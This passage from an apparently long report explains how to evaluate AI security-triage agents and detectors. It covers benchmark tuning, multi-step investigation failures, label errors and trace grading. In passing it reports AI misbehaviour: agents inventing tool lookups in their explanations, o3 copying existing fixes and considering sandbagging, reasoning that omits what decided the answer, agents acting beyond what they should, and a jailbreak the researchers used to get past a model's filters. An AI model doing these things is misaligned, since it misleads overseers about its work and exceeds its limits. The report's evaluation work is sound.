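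Even blind adjustment raises the score. Suppose the vendor tries ten settings, each with a true recall of 80%, and reports the best. If the results were independent, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one setting would catch 19 or more of the 20 attacks. The vendor could then report at least 95% recall without having improved anything. Real settings resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller, but an engineer who looks at the missed cases can raise the score further by choosing settings that catch them.

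Kaya and colleagues' study shows how choosing a model by its test data can inflate the result. They trained many versions of each detector and reported the average of the best 20. One sandbox-trained design had a recall of 11.2% on endpoints when they chose the best versions by sandbox results, and 16.7%, about half as much again, when they chose by the endpoint test itself. The researchers say they had too little endpoint malware to set some aside for this choice, so their headline endpoint figures are, if anything, too high.

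Arp and colleagues recommend using separate data for choosing settings, and setting aside the final test cases early and leaving them unused until the end. In a trial, the buyer can give the vendor one set of cases to tune on and score the product on another set that the vendor has not seen. The two sets should not contain variants of the same attack, or tuning on the first will inflate the score on the second.

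Test cases are hard to keep secret when a product runs on the vendor's own servers, because the vendor receives each case as soon as the product examines it. A buyer who scores the product on Monday, lets the vendor adjust it, and wants a fair score on Friday needs new cases. Attacks from public collections pose a similar problem, because the vendor may have trained on them long before the trial began. The buyer can compare the product's recall on these attacks with its recall on attacks that the evaluation team wrote itself. Much higher recall on the public attacks is a good reason to give them less weight, although it doesn't prove that the vendor trained on them, since the team's own attacks may be harder.

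## How do investigations made of many steps go wrong?

Fresh cases give a fair score, but the score doesn't show where a wrong verdict began. An agent can go wrong at any step of the investigation.

Suppose someone requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server records an error, and a detection rule turns the error into an alert. The sender may have mistyped the page name, or the request may be one of thousands from a program that guesses page names until it finds something an attacker can use, a technique called directory enumeration. The agent reads the alert, which lists the time, the page name and the sender's address, and chooses a search. In the second case, searching the logs for the page name may find only the original request, because the program requests each name once, while searching for the sender's address finds the thousands of others. After reading each result, the agent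 either searches again or stops and dismisses or escalates the alert.

The agent can choose a useless search, misread a good result, stop too early or reach a conclusion that contradicts its own evidence. Elastic, which sells security software, also warns of models that describe a VirusTotal lookup they never made and then call a malicious file clean.

### Ten steps at 95% each

If an agent gets each step of an investigation right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the verdict, the chance of a right verdict after ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After 20 steps it is 36%. To reach the right verdict 95% of the time in a ten-step investigation, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

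Mistakes do less damage in real investigations. An agent that searches the wrong hour may notice an odd result and widen the search. If it repairs half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5%, and ten steps succeed 78% of the time. Mistakes also cluster in the same investigations. If an agent gets every step wrong on 5% of alerts and every step right on the rest, it still averages 95% per step, but 95% of its investigations are sound. And since there are only two verdicts, a botched investigation can reach the right one by luck, especially when most alerts are harmless and the agent tends to dismiss alerts.

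*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on the arithmetic. Its test, SIABench, includes 25 investigations taken from training sites for security analysts, with 229 questions such as which address scanned the network and what the attacker downloaded. The best of 11 language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82% of an average investigation's questions correctly, but got every question right in only eight of the 25 investigations. The chain calculation, assuming nine independent questions per investigation, predicts about four. It is therefore correct in predicting a steep fall from 82%, but overstates the fall.

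Some of the bunching comes from questions that depend on each other. A model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from recorded traffic can't answer any later question about that PDF. Newer models also recovered from failed steps more often. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of all questions, typically after four or five failed attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tried other approaches and gave up on fewer than 2%.

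### Five ways to investigate 1,247 alerts

The chain calculation treats every mistake alike, so it can't identify the ones that lead an agent to dismiss an attack. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) looked for those mistakes in agents' traces, the recorded sequences of their steps. They built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of logs from a staged attack campaign into Wazuh, an open-source system that collects a network's logs, lets analysts search them and raises alerts. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, including 225 that the attack caused.

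For each alert, an agent received the alert and the same few search tools, but not the relevant logs. It had to find those logs and then escalate or dismiss the alert without seeing the correct answer. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organising this work, all with the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Search limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Searches a little, then decides in one pass | 3 |
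| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 |

Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The simplest approach, Direct-Prompt, did best, with an F1 of 0.744 and about 5,000 tokens used per alert, while Chain-of-Verification had an F1 of 0.371 and used about 33,000. Self-Consistency passed only 8.5% of alerts to analysts, which a vendor could advertise as a large cut in workload, but it dismissed 54% of the attack alerts.

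The evidence was usually available. All five approaches had the same logs and tools, and for 199 of the 225 attack alerts, at least one approach escalated the alert.

An agent that misses 40% of the alerts may still catch the attacks behind them, because one attack can set off many alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from directory enumeration and 47 of the 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, so an analyst would have heard about both. The rate per alert matters more when a careful intruder sets off only one or two. The sample had only five other attack alerts, three from service scanning and two from an intruder gaining higher privileges, which is too few to show how the agents handle those kinds of attack.

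### Empty searches

The most damaging of the three recurring faults in the traces was that agents tended to dismiss alerts when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that never retrieved a record.

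An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. An agent that searches for the guessed page name, finds no other request for it and dismisses the alert has learned nothing about the sender. None of the five approaches checked whether the agent had searched enough before it drew a conclusion.

When the agents dismissed alerts without having found any records, they were right no more often than if they had dismissed alerts at random. Of the 1,148 alerts they dismissed this way, 937 (82%) were harmless, but 82% of all the alerts in the sample were harmless too.

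More searching didn't solve this problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty searches. That may be why the approach with the fewest searches performed best. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, so they judged evidence about equally well, but ReAct ended up with no evidence more often.

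These are correlations, so better searching might not fix all of the 211. Some attacks leave few traces, which may make them harder both to search for and to recognise.

### Second thoughts and quick dismissals

The second fault was in self-review, which developers often add to agents as a safeguard. Two of the five approaches had the model reconsider its verdict, and both got worse.

| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
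|---|---|---|
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| Wrong verdicts repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

The reviews had some ability to tell wrong verdicts from right ones. The published figures imply that Self-Refine had about 117 wrong verdicts and 1,130 right ones before its review, which changed 14% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones. But there were almost ten times as many right verdicts, so the review spoiled about five for every one it corrected, which is the base-rate problem again, this time inside the agent. To break even, the review could have changed no more than 1.4% of the right verdicts.

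Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, which might have been acceptable if its review had also caught more attacks, but it caught six fewer attack alerts than before. Chain-of-Verification's catches fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new records and had only interpreted the same evidence differently.

The third fault was that the agents took no more care over dismissing alerts than over escalating them. An analyst looks at an escalated alert and can correct a mistake, but probably nobody will look at a dismissed one again, so the agent should have better grounds for dismissing. The number of searches before a dismissal and before an escalation differed by at most 25%. Four of the five approaches ran fewer searches that returned something before dismissing than before escalating. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before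 an escalation.

### A redesigned agent

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which splits the investigation among several roles. The same language model plays three of them under different instructions:

1. The Strategist chooses up to five searches, then commits to a verdict and cites its evidence. Ordinary code runs the searches and records every result, including the empty ones, in a log that nobody can overwrite.
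2. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
3. The Judge either decides or sends the Strategist back for specific missing evidence, for up to three rounds.

Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of an attack, while dismissing one requires either evidence of a harmless explanation or a search complete enough to justify closing it.

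In one case, the alert reported a successful login to an employee's mail account. The Strategist found seven logins in three minutes from one address, thought this too fast for a person and declared an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that mail programs reconnect this way. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

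On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA had an F1 of 0.958 and missed seven attack alerts (3.1%). It passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts, close to the 18.0% that were real attacks. It averaged 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always retrieved at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts and was right each time. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification.

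### Testing a design on the alerts that shaped it

Tsegai and colleagues found the faults in these 1,247 alerts, designed AIDA to avoid them, and then tested it on the same alerts. Although they adjusted the wording of the instructions on 170 other alerts and then froze it, those alerts came from the same four days and campaign, so the result is closer to a score on tuning cases than to one on unseen attacks.

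The instructions suit this campaign very well, since 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning of some kind. They tell the Strategist that for scanning and similar alerts, the content of the alert may be the only sign of an attack, and that finding no related events doesn't mean the alert is harmless.

An experiment with parts of AIDA removed suggests that these instructions matter more than the debate between the roles. On 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, the Strategist caught 50 attacks without the Adversary and the Judge, as many as the complete system. The debate cut false alarms from five to one but increased token use more than fivefold, and the difference in F1 (0.917 against 0.952) could be due to chance. Tsegai and colleagues did not report how the five older approaches would do with the Strategist's instructions, so much of AIDA's lead could come from better instructions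 and record-keeping.

The alerts were also easy to tell apart by type. Two of Wazuh's rules, both about web server errors, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. A two-line program that escalated every alert from those rules and dismissed the rest would have an F1 of 0.989, better than AIDA's. Nobody could have written that program without seeing the answers, and it would be useless on a network where customers cause the same errors by mistyping addresses. But because such a simple program can score so high, a high score on this test is poor evidence that an agent investigates well.

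A second scenario is more convincing. Without changing the instructions, Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on 337 alerts from another recorded campaign, which included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. However, the Wilson interval for 19 out of 20 runs from 76% to 99%, and the alerts come from the same family of recordings. They reported no results for the five older approaches on these alerts, so it is unknown whether AIDA also outperforms them on new attacks. The one miss came from the mistake described at the start of this section. AIDA searched for a page name that appeared only once in a sweep, and all three roles agreed to dismiss the alert.

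AIDA's results also depend heavily on the model. Across five open-weight models, its F1 on the 300 alerts ranged from 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, which is similar in size. Additional rounds corrected seven of GPT-OSS 120B's mistakes, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 wrong verdicts and made 33 right ones wrong. The model matters more than the multi-agent design, so a vendor's description of the design is incomplete unless it names the model.

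Each approach also ran only once on each alert, so nothing in the experiment shows how often AIDA's verdicts flip.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

Much better results are available. Besides its long investigations, SIABench has 135 alerts for triage, and each comes with a recording of the network traffic around it, cut to about 10,000 packets. The agent has to decide whether the alert is real. On 100 of these alerts, half of them attacks, Jajodia and colleagues report:

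| Model | Attacks caught | False alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

On the other 35 alerts, GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false ones and caught four of the five attacks.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4.1, which surely accounts for some of the gap. But GPT-4o-mini is older and smaller than GPT-4.1 and still caught 86% of these attacks, while the best approach in ALERT-BENCH caught 60%. The most likely explanation is that the agent in SIABench can't search in the wrong place, because someone has already found the right place. The alerts and the share of attacks also differ, so we can't tell from two tests how much each factor contributes.

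The recordings are also cleaner than real traffic. In the set of 100, attacks and ordinary traffic came from separate recordings, so the agent doesn't have to pick the attacker's packets out of everyone else's, as it would on a company's network.

A trial can easily turn into a test like SIABench if the evaluator exports the relevant logs with each alert, or connects the product to a quiet test network where nearly every search lands on the staged attack. Two products with equally good judgement will then get the same score, even if one usually searches for the wrong thing. The buyer discovers the difference after installation, when the logs cover thousands of machines and nobody has picked out the relevant entries.

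Sometimes the evaluator also supplies the plan. In SIABench's long investigations, the agent works through a list of questions one at a time, so it always has a next thing to look for. When GPT-5 got all the questions at once, its score on network investigations fell from 88% to 75%. In a real investigation, the agent would have to think of the questions itself.

Investigations can also stop for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. GPT-5 triggered its provider's policy filters on some of the SIABench tasks, and the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions) to get it to finish them. A company's triage agent needs to handle malicious material every day without a jailbreak.

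### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1 is an old model, so its 40% miss rate is weak evidence about a product bought now. The 2026 tests suggest that newer models are much better at judging what they are given but still poor at finding what nobody has pointed out.

The most favourable result comes from *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), in which Amazon Web Services tested its own agent. The researchers replayed attacks based on 129 past incidents in cloud accounts, producing 794 cases with realistic logs that the agent had to search itself. Over ten runs it caught 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless alerts, with a standard deviation of one to three percentage points. An agent that does its own searching therefore need not miss 40% of attacks. The agent did worse on alerts about malicious files, where it dismissed fewer than half of the harmless ones.

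The investigations were less thorough than one would expect from the verdicts. Security engineers had listed the facts that a thorough investigation should uncover, and the agent reported only 41.9% of those that were not already in the alert. This figure is rough because a program judged whether the agent had reported a fact by how much the wording overlapped. An analyst needs the missing facts, such as which other accounts the attacker used, to contain the intrusion, but a trial that scores only the verdict does not measure whether the agent found them.

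*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten computers that attackers had already broken into. For each computer, a model received the disk and the alerts from a security product, and had to write a report on the intrusion and a plan for cleaning up. The models usually found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but struggled with intrusions that had set off no alert. On average they identified 75% of the items the test listed under the intrusion itself, such as malicious programs, and 59% of the mechanisms that let an attacker come back after a restart. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% over detection and planning combined, and no model completely solved any of the ten cases. Three other language models did the grading, so small differences between models mean little.

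Threat hunting starts without an alert. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) conclude in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* that current models are poorly suited to it, despite strong results on sets of prepared questions. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the test gave 11 models a briefing and a searchable database of Windows logs, and covered 105 attack procedures in more than 880 runs. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the attack evidence in every category of attacker behaviour, and none did. This is a demanding standard, because one weak category is enough to fail. The test comes from Simbian, which sells security software built on such models.

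Giving a model the evidence doesn't always work either, even with late-2026 models. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company's network with 35 kinds of logs, attacks that left traces across several systems, and harmless activity that resembled the attacks. A language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. It removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed so many real alerts that 31% to 44% of the attacks it was judging disappeared from the analysts' queue. False explanations that attackers had planted in the logs raised the losses further. Similar help may have produced such different results on SIABench because each of its alerts concerns one stretch of traffic, whereas here no single event was conclusive.

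Canale got better results by limiting what its model, Gemini 4, could decide. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts, and the model could close the others only when it was at least 90% confident. In three simulated networks, 80% of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it judged. In three new networks, it dismissed four. The complete system still found only about 60% of the attacks, mostly because the earlier stages had never raised an alert for the others. A buyer who tests only the triage agent won't see those missed attacks.

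### Recognised, then dismissed

An agent can also find a threat, describe it correctly and still let it through. Yang and colleagues read the reports of detectors that had missed malicious agent skills to find out why. The detector skill-vetter had 177 misses across three language models, counting a skill once for each model that missed it. In 151 of these, it had identified the malicious part but decided that it was no reason to block the skill. The same happened in 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses.

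| Reason for letting the skill through | skill-vetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The files contain no code that carries out the attack | 92 | 90 |
| The behaviour does no direct harm | 20 | 65 |
| It is a matter of quality or policy, or otherwise out of scope | 20 | 120 |
| The user can fix the problem before installing | 19 | – |
| The finding disappears from the report without explanation | – | 29 |
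| The behaviour is intended or legitimate | – | 20 |
| Total | 151 | 324 |

A skill can be harmful without containing code, because an AI agent follows written instructions. One malicious skill contained no harmful program, only a notice that users had to download a tool from elsewhere and run it first. As with the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH, the detectors treated the absence of one kind of evidence as a sign of safety. In another case, skill-vetter flagged that a skill would download and run unverified code and advised the user to remove or check that part, but still passed the skill with the code in it.

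Simple rule-based detectors fail differently. They mostly miss malicious skills because no rule matches the attack, and a vendor can respond by writing another rule. Better recognition won't help a detector that already recognises the attack. In skillspector, the review step cut the false-positive rate from 17% with rules alone to 7% with Qwen3.6, but across the three models it also cleared malicious skills in 109 cases where the rules alone would have blocked them.

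Yang and colleagues tried to repair skill-vetter by adding instructions aimed at the mistakes they had found. Unlike Tsegai and colleagues, they tested the repair on skills they had not analysed, including a separate collection with 154 malicious skills. F1 improved in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On the separate collection, the average number of malicious skills missed fell from 52 to 32 for GPT-5.4 and from 103 to 65 for DeepSeek-V4, but rose from 109 to 114 for Qwen3.6.

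## How can an evaluator tell whether the reasoning was sound?

Counting missed malicious skills only makes sense if the skills were labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues manually rechecked the labels of skills collected from real hubs and confirmed 95 of the 157 labelled malicious in MalWild and 148 of the 193 in MalSkillBench-Wild.

The researchers called a skill malicious if it was designed to compromise its user and suspicious if its purpose was unclear, for example because it contained unexplained hidden instructions. A skill with a legitimate purpose was risky if it could still do damage and benign if it could not. Of the 62 MalWild skills they didn't confirm as malicious, 34 were benign and 28 were risky or suspicious. An earlier team had confirmed all 157 MalWild skills as malicious after examining 98,380 skills, so the two teams of specialists disagreed about more than a third of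 the 157.

### What wrong labels do to a score

On MalWild's original labels, a detector that blocked exactly the 95 confirmed skills would have a recall of 61%, and a detector that blocked everything would have 100%.

Less extreme errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases labeled as attacks are really harmless. Product A catches 95% of real attacks and flags 5% of harmless cases like these. Product B catches 85% and flags 60%. A catches 76 real attacks and flags one harmless case, for a score of 77. B catches 68 and flags 12, for a score of 80. A buyer comparing these scores would choose B, which misses three times as many real attacks.

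Mislabeled attacks among the harmless cases limit how low a false-positive rate an evaluator can measure. If 1% of 10,000 supposedly harmless events are attacks that nobody noticed, a perfect product raises 100 correct alarms, which the evaluator counts as a false-positive rate of 1%. A product watching a million events a day may need a rate of 0.002%, and the evaluator can't tell from these labels whether it meets that.

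While reading the detectors' misses, Yang and colleagues found six more skills with wrong labels. Four contained invisible characters but no attack, and two had no malicious content in their files. But rechecking only the surprising results can't reveal a wrong label that happens to match the detector's verdict.

### Labelling the same case several times

*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a more systematic method, used in the company's Deception Benchmark. The benchmark contains 14,822 pieces of code, some with a real vulnerability and others that only look vulnerable.

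1. Several reviewers examine each label without seeing each other's judgements or the reasoning behind the original label.
2. If a reviewer disagrees with the label, an adjudicator weighs the original reasoning against the objection.
3. People review the cases that remain unresolved.
4. AWS repeats the process until reviewers dispute fewer than 3% of the scored samples. It aims for fewer than 1% still in dispute after people have reviewed them.

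AWS moves any sample with a disputed label to an unscored pool instead of correcting the label, so a mistaken objection can remove a sample from the scored set but can't add a wrong label. People checked 100 of the 9,695 scored samples at random and found no errors. By the statistical rule of three, up to about 3% of the labels, or nearly 300, could still be wrong.

The process has two weaknesses. AWS uses language models as well as people, and models with similar training can make the same mistake even when they don't see each other's answers. Leaving out disputed cases also tends to make a test easier than real work, as it did for Kaya and colleagues' malware detector, though AWS makes its test harder by discarding samples that leading models classified easily.

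A buyer with 50 cases can do a small version of this. Two analysts label the cases independently, and the evaluator reports the product's results on the disputed cases separately instead of dropping them.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Even with perfect labels, a correct verdict can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. When AWS asked Mistral Large directly whether each sample was vulnerable, the model missed almost none of the vulnerable samples but also flagged 99% of the safe ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test containing only vulnerable code.

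An agent's mistake is usually harder to see. Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to copy 40 gigabytes from a payroll server to an outside storage address at two in the morning, and an alert reports the transfer. Agent A checks the login history and the scheduled jobs, finds that the account logged in from a new device and that no backup was due, and escalates. Agent B escalates because the transfer was large and happened at night. Both are right to escalate, but they reach different conclusions on the next two alerts.

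| Alert | Truth | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB at 2 a.m., unknown device, no backup due | Attack | Escalates | Escalates |
| 40 GB at 2 a.m., usual device, backup due | Harmless | Dismisses | Escalates |
| 200 MB at 11 a.m., unknown device, no backup due | Attack | Escalates | Dismisses |

Agent B's rule might work for years on a network that never runs backups at night, and then miss an intruder who takes a small file during office hours.

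Real detectors behave like Agent B. In Yang and colleagues' study, the skillscan-security detector's rule for undeclared network access matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the harmless ones, so a match is weak evidence of an attack. Another detector, skill-vetter, often raised concerns because a skill's code was missing or unreadable. Such concerns get some malicious skills blocked, but they also accounted for 107 of the 707 findings the researchers examined from its false alarms. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as recognised only if a finding described the malicious behaviour itself. They applied this standard only to the skills that detectors had missed, so it is unknown how many of the caught skills were caught for a bad reason.

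Sometimes an agent looks up the answer instead of working it out. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, read transcripts of agents repairing known faults in public software and found that some had searched for existing fixes online. OpenAI's model o3, for example, looked at the latest version of the software on GitHub. A triage agent that can read the company's calendar or ticket system could likewise get the answer from the evaluator's note about the test.

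An evaluator can expose many bad reasons without reading them, by testing pairs of similar cases that need different verdicts. Many of AWS's samples come as a vulnerable version and a safe version that differ by one small fix. Another 2,707 samples put the same code in different surroundings, where, for example, a network rule may block the attack. A product that judges by general appearance will give both cases the same verdict and get one wrong. None of the 12 models, each tested with two kinds of prompt, kept both its false-positive and false-negative rates below 10%. In the payroll example, the evaluator would keep the alert and change only the device and the backup schedule. An agent's verdict can also change by chance, so the evaluator should run both versions several times.

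### The explanation and the trace

Most triage agents deliver a written explanation with the verdict. The same language model writes both, and its explanation can describe steps that never happened, such as the invented VirusTotal lookups that Elastic warns about. A reader can't tell from the explanation, because an invented result reads like a real one. An evaluator can tell from the trace of the run, which contains a call to the lookup tool only if the lookup happened. The trace of a real lookup also contains the file's fingerprint and the tool's reply, which in one of Elastic's examples was that 65 antivirus engines had flagged the file.

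Tool calls and replies are strong evidence because ordinary software records them. Traces also contain the model's written reasoning between the calls, which deserves less trust. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are old now, but the experiment shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer.

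Written reasoning can still reveal things that the final answer doesn't. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which o3 considered underperforming on purpose and then answered honestly, so its final answer looked the same as that of a model that had never considered it. An evaluator can therefore treat a suspicious passage as a reason to investigate, but shouldn't treat the absence of one as proof that the reasoning was sound.

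A genuine tool call shows that the agent received a result, but not that the result affected the verdict. The evaluator can test this by replacing the result. If VirusTotal's reply changes from 65 engines flagging the file to none, and the agent still calls the file malicious for the same stated reason, the lookup did not affect the verdict. For this test, the vendor must let the evaluator connect a stand-in for the lookup service.

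### Scoring a trace

Researchers increasingly grade the steps as well as the verdict. *DiagChain* (2026), a test of how well agents reconstruct attacks, cites results from recent investigation tests as a reason to measure intermediate progress, use of evidence and choice of tools.

Before seeing any product's output, the evaluator lists the facts a sound investigation has to find. For the payroll alert, these might be which device logged in, whether a backup was due and who controls the storage address. Suppose a third agent finds that the device is new and that no backup was due, and escalates. It also writes that the storage address belongs to a known criminal group, although the trace contains no search for the address's owner. The agent retrieved two of the three required facts. Its explanation makes four claims (the 40 gigabytes, the new device, the lack of a scheduled backup and the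 criminal group), and the trace supports the first three.

The share of required evidence that the agent retrieved corresponds to recall and shows whether it searched thoroughly enough. The share of its claims that have support corresponds to precision and shows whether an analyst can believe its report. An agent can score well on one and badly on the other, so averaging them hides the low score.

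Elastic combines them with the verdict in a single score out of ten for answer quality and tool choice. A plausible answer without the necessary tool calls can score at most six. That is still generous for an invented lookup, and a buyer who looks only at averages might not notice the invention. Elastic counts crashes and timeouts separately, so they aren't blended into the quality score. Its rankings changed with the task, and a model that was excellent at open-ended threat hunting could be mediocre at a multi-step response.

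To avoid handling real malware, Elastic gave the malicious file in its staged intrusion the well-known fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus engines flag by design. Elastic marks a model wrong if it calls the file clean, but an analyst who recognised the fingerprint would say the file was a harmless test. A model could also give the expected verdict without a lookup by recalling that antivirus engines flag EICAR, and only the trace would reveal this.

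Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) use a formula to award partial credit in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They staged eight attacks in a fictional company, collected 57 tables of logs, and drew a graph that links each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses it involves. Each question starts the agent at one alert and asks for a fact several links away.

A correct answer earns 1. After a wrong answer, the program checks the agent's submission for the intermediate findings. The finding just before the answer earns 0.4, the one before that earns 0.4², or 0.16, and so on. Suppose the path runs from a fraudulent email to a stolen account, then to a machine, and finally to the attacker's address. An agent that names the account and the machine but gets the address wrong earns 0.56. An agent that finds only the email earns 0.064. Partial credit always stays below two thirds, the limit of the series 0.4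 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ….

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. It could have reached that average by solving about 61% of the questions and getting nothing for the rest, or by solving one in ten and earning about 0.56 on the rest, which would make it a very different product. A buyer who sees an average that includes partial credit should ask how many cases the agent solved completely.

The formula also rewards the submitted answer and not the search behind it, so a lucky guess at the address earns full marks. The researchers point out that many paths can lead to the same answer, and that some are missing from the graph. An agent that follows a missing path and fails at the last step may therefore earn nothing for good work.

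### Can a language model do the grading?

Elastic's full test has 21 prompts for each of more than two dozen models, or over 500 conversations to grade. A second language model can read them quickly. Elastic hides the models' names from the judge, whether a person or a model, and removes clues such as vendor names in labels. This prevents favouritism, but Elastic doesn't report how often its judge agrees with security experts.

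Forrester calls this kind of grading inherently unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues are more optimistic, because checking a finished trace for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out the investigation. A model, or sometimes a short script, can answer a question like "Did the agent search the login history before it dismissed the alert?" well, but a grader is much more likely to err on a broad question like "Was this a good investigation?"

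Kirgis and colleagues recommend writing such questions into a rubric, refining it on example traces, and then comparing the judge with human graders on traces not used for refining. The comparison should include roughly as many bad traces as good ones, because the agreement rate is misleading when bad traces are rare. Suppose the graders find that 10 of 100 investigations are unsound. A judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time, while a judge that catches six of the unsound investigations and wrongly flags four sound ones agrees 92% of the time.

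Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, separates the two judges. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two graders would match if each flagged traces at random, at its own usual rate. For the judge that approves everything, it is 90%, so kappa is 0. For the other judge, it is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, and kappa is 0.56. Two experts should also grade the same traces, because a judge may be good enough if it disagrees with one expert no more often than the other expert does.

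Kirgis and colleagues used model judges to check the answer key of the airline version of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two models read the traces and the official answers without seeing the grades, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and errors in the database or the grading. Without those tasks, the agents' average chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search started from tasks that agents failed, so it was better at finding faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

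The traces also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break company policy when a customer kept pushing, although the two had similar scores on τ-bench.

### Judge the reasoning or the protection?

Joshua Saxe, who helped lead Meta's AI security work before co-founding a company that builds defensive agents, argues that evaluators have to assess more than verdicts. Makers of malware classifiers could use a fixed test set to tell whether a change had helped, but Saxe writes in *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense* that this method doesn't carry over to an agent that spends an hour on a single investigation. According to a third-party summary of his 2026 talk *The Hard Part Isn't Building the Agent*, precision, recall and F1 also become unreliable because security labels are too often wrong, with error rates of 1% to 3%. The summary says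 evaluators should instead assess an agent's reasoning as they would a human engineer's.

Managers judge human analysts' reasoning separately from their results. If an analyst checks the right logs and considers an innocent explanation, but dismisses an alert about a real attack because a server had stopped recording, the manager fixes the server. If an analyst reaches the right answer by guessing, the manager needs to talk to the analyst about the guessing.

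The opposing view is that a customer pays for stopped attacks and shouldn't care how the product stops them. The guidelines of AMTSO, an association of security testers and vendors, lean toward this view. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the same objection under the slogan "a win is a win". An evaluator who insists on familiar steps may also penalize an agent for finding a better method.

A system can analyze threats well and still protect poorly. The study *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026) gave eight language models real tools for containing an attack. Whenever the models acted, they correctly named the true threat, but they also acted in 45% to 97.5% of the episodes they should have left alone. An evaluator grading only their descriptions of the threat would have rated them highly. According to the slides for another of Saxe's talks, *The dam on AI security automation will break*,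 security teams prefer detectors they can understand, even when these are less accurate. A grader may therefore reward an explanation simply for being convincing. The slides also report that hand-written rules usually outperform machine learning at detection, and a rule offers no reasoning to grade.

Saxe's point about labels is strong for alerts from live traffic, where nobody knows for certain what happened, but much weaker for staged attacks, because the evaluator launched them and can check that they ran. Grading the reasoning doesn't remove the need for labels, since an expert still has to decide what evidence the agent should have found, and experts can disagree about that too. But a trace gives the expert something to examine when the label and the verdict conflict.

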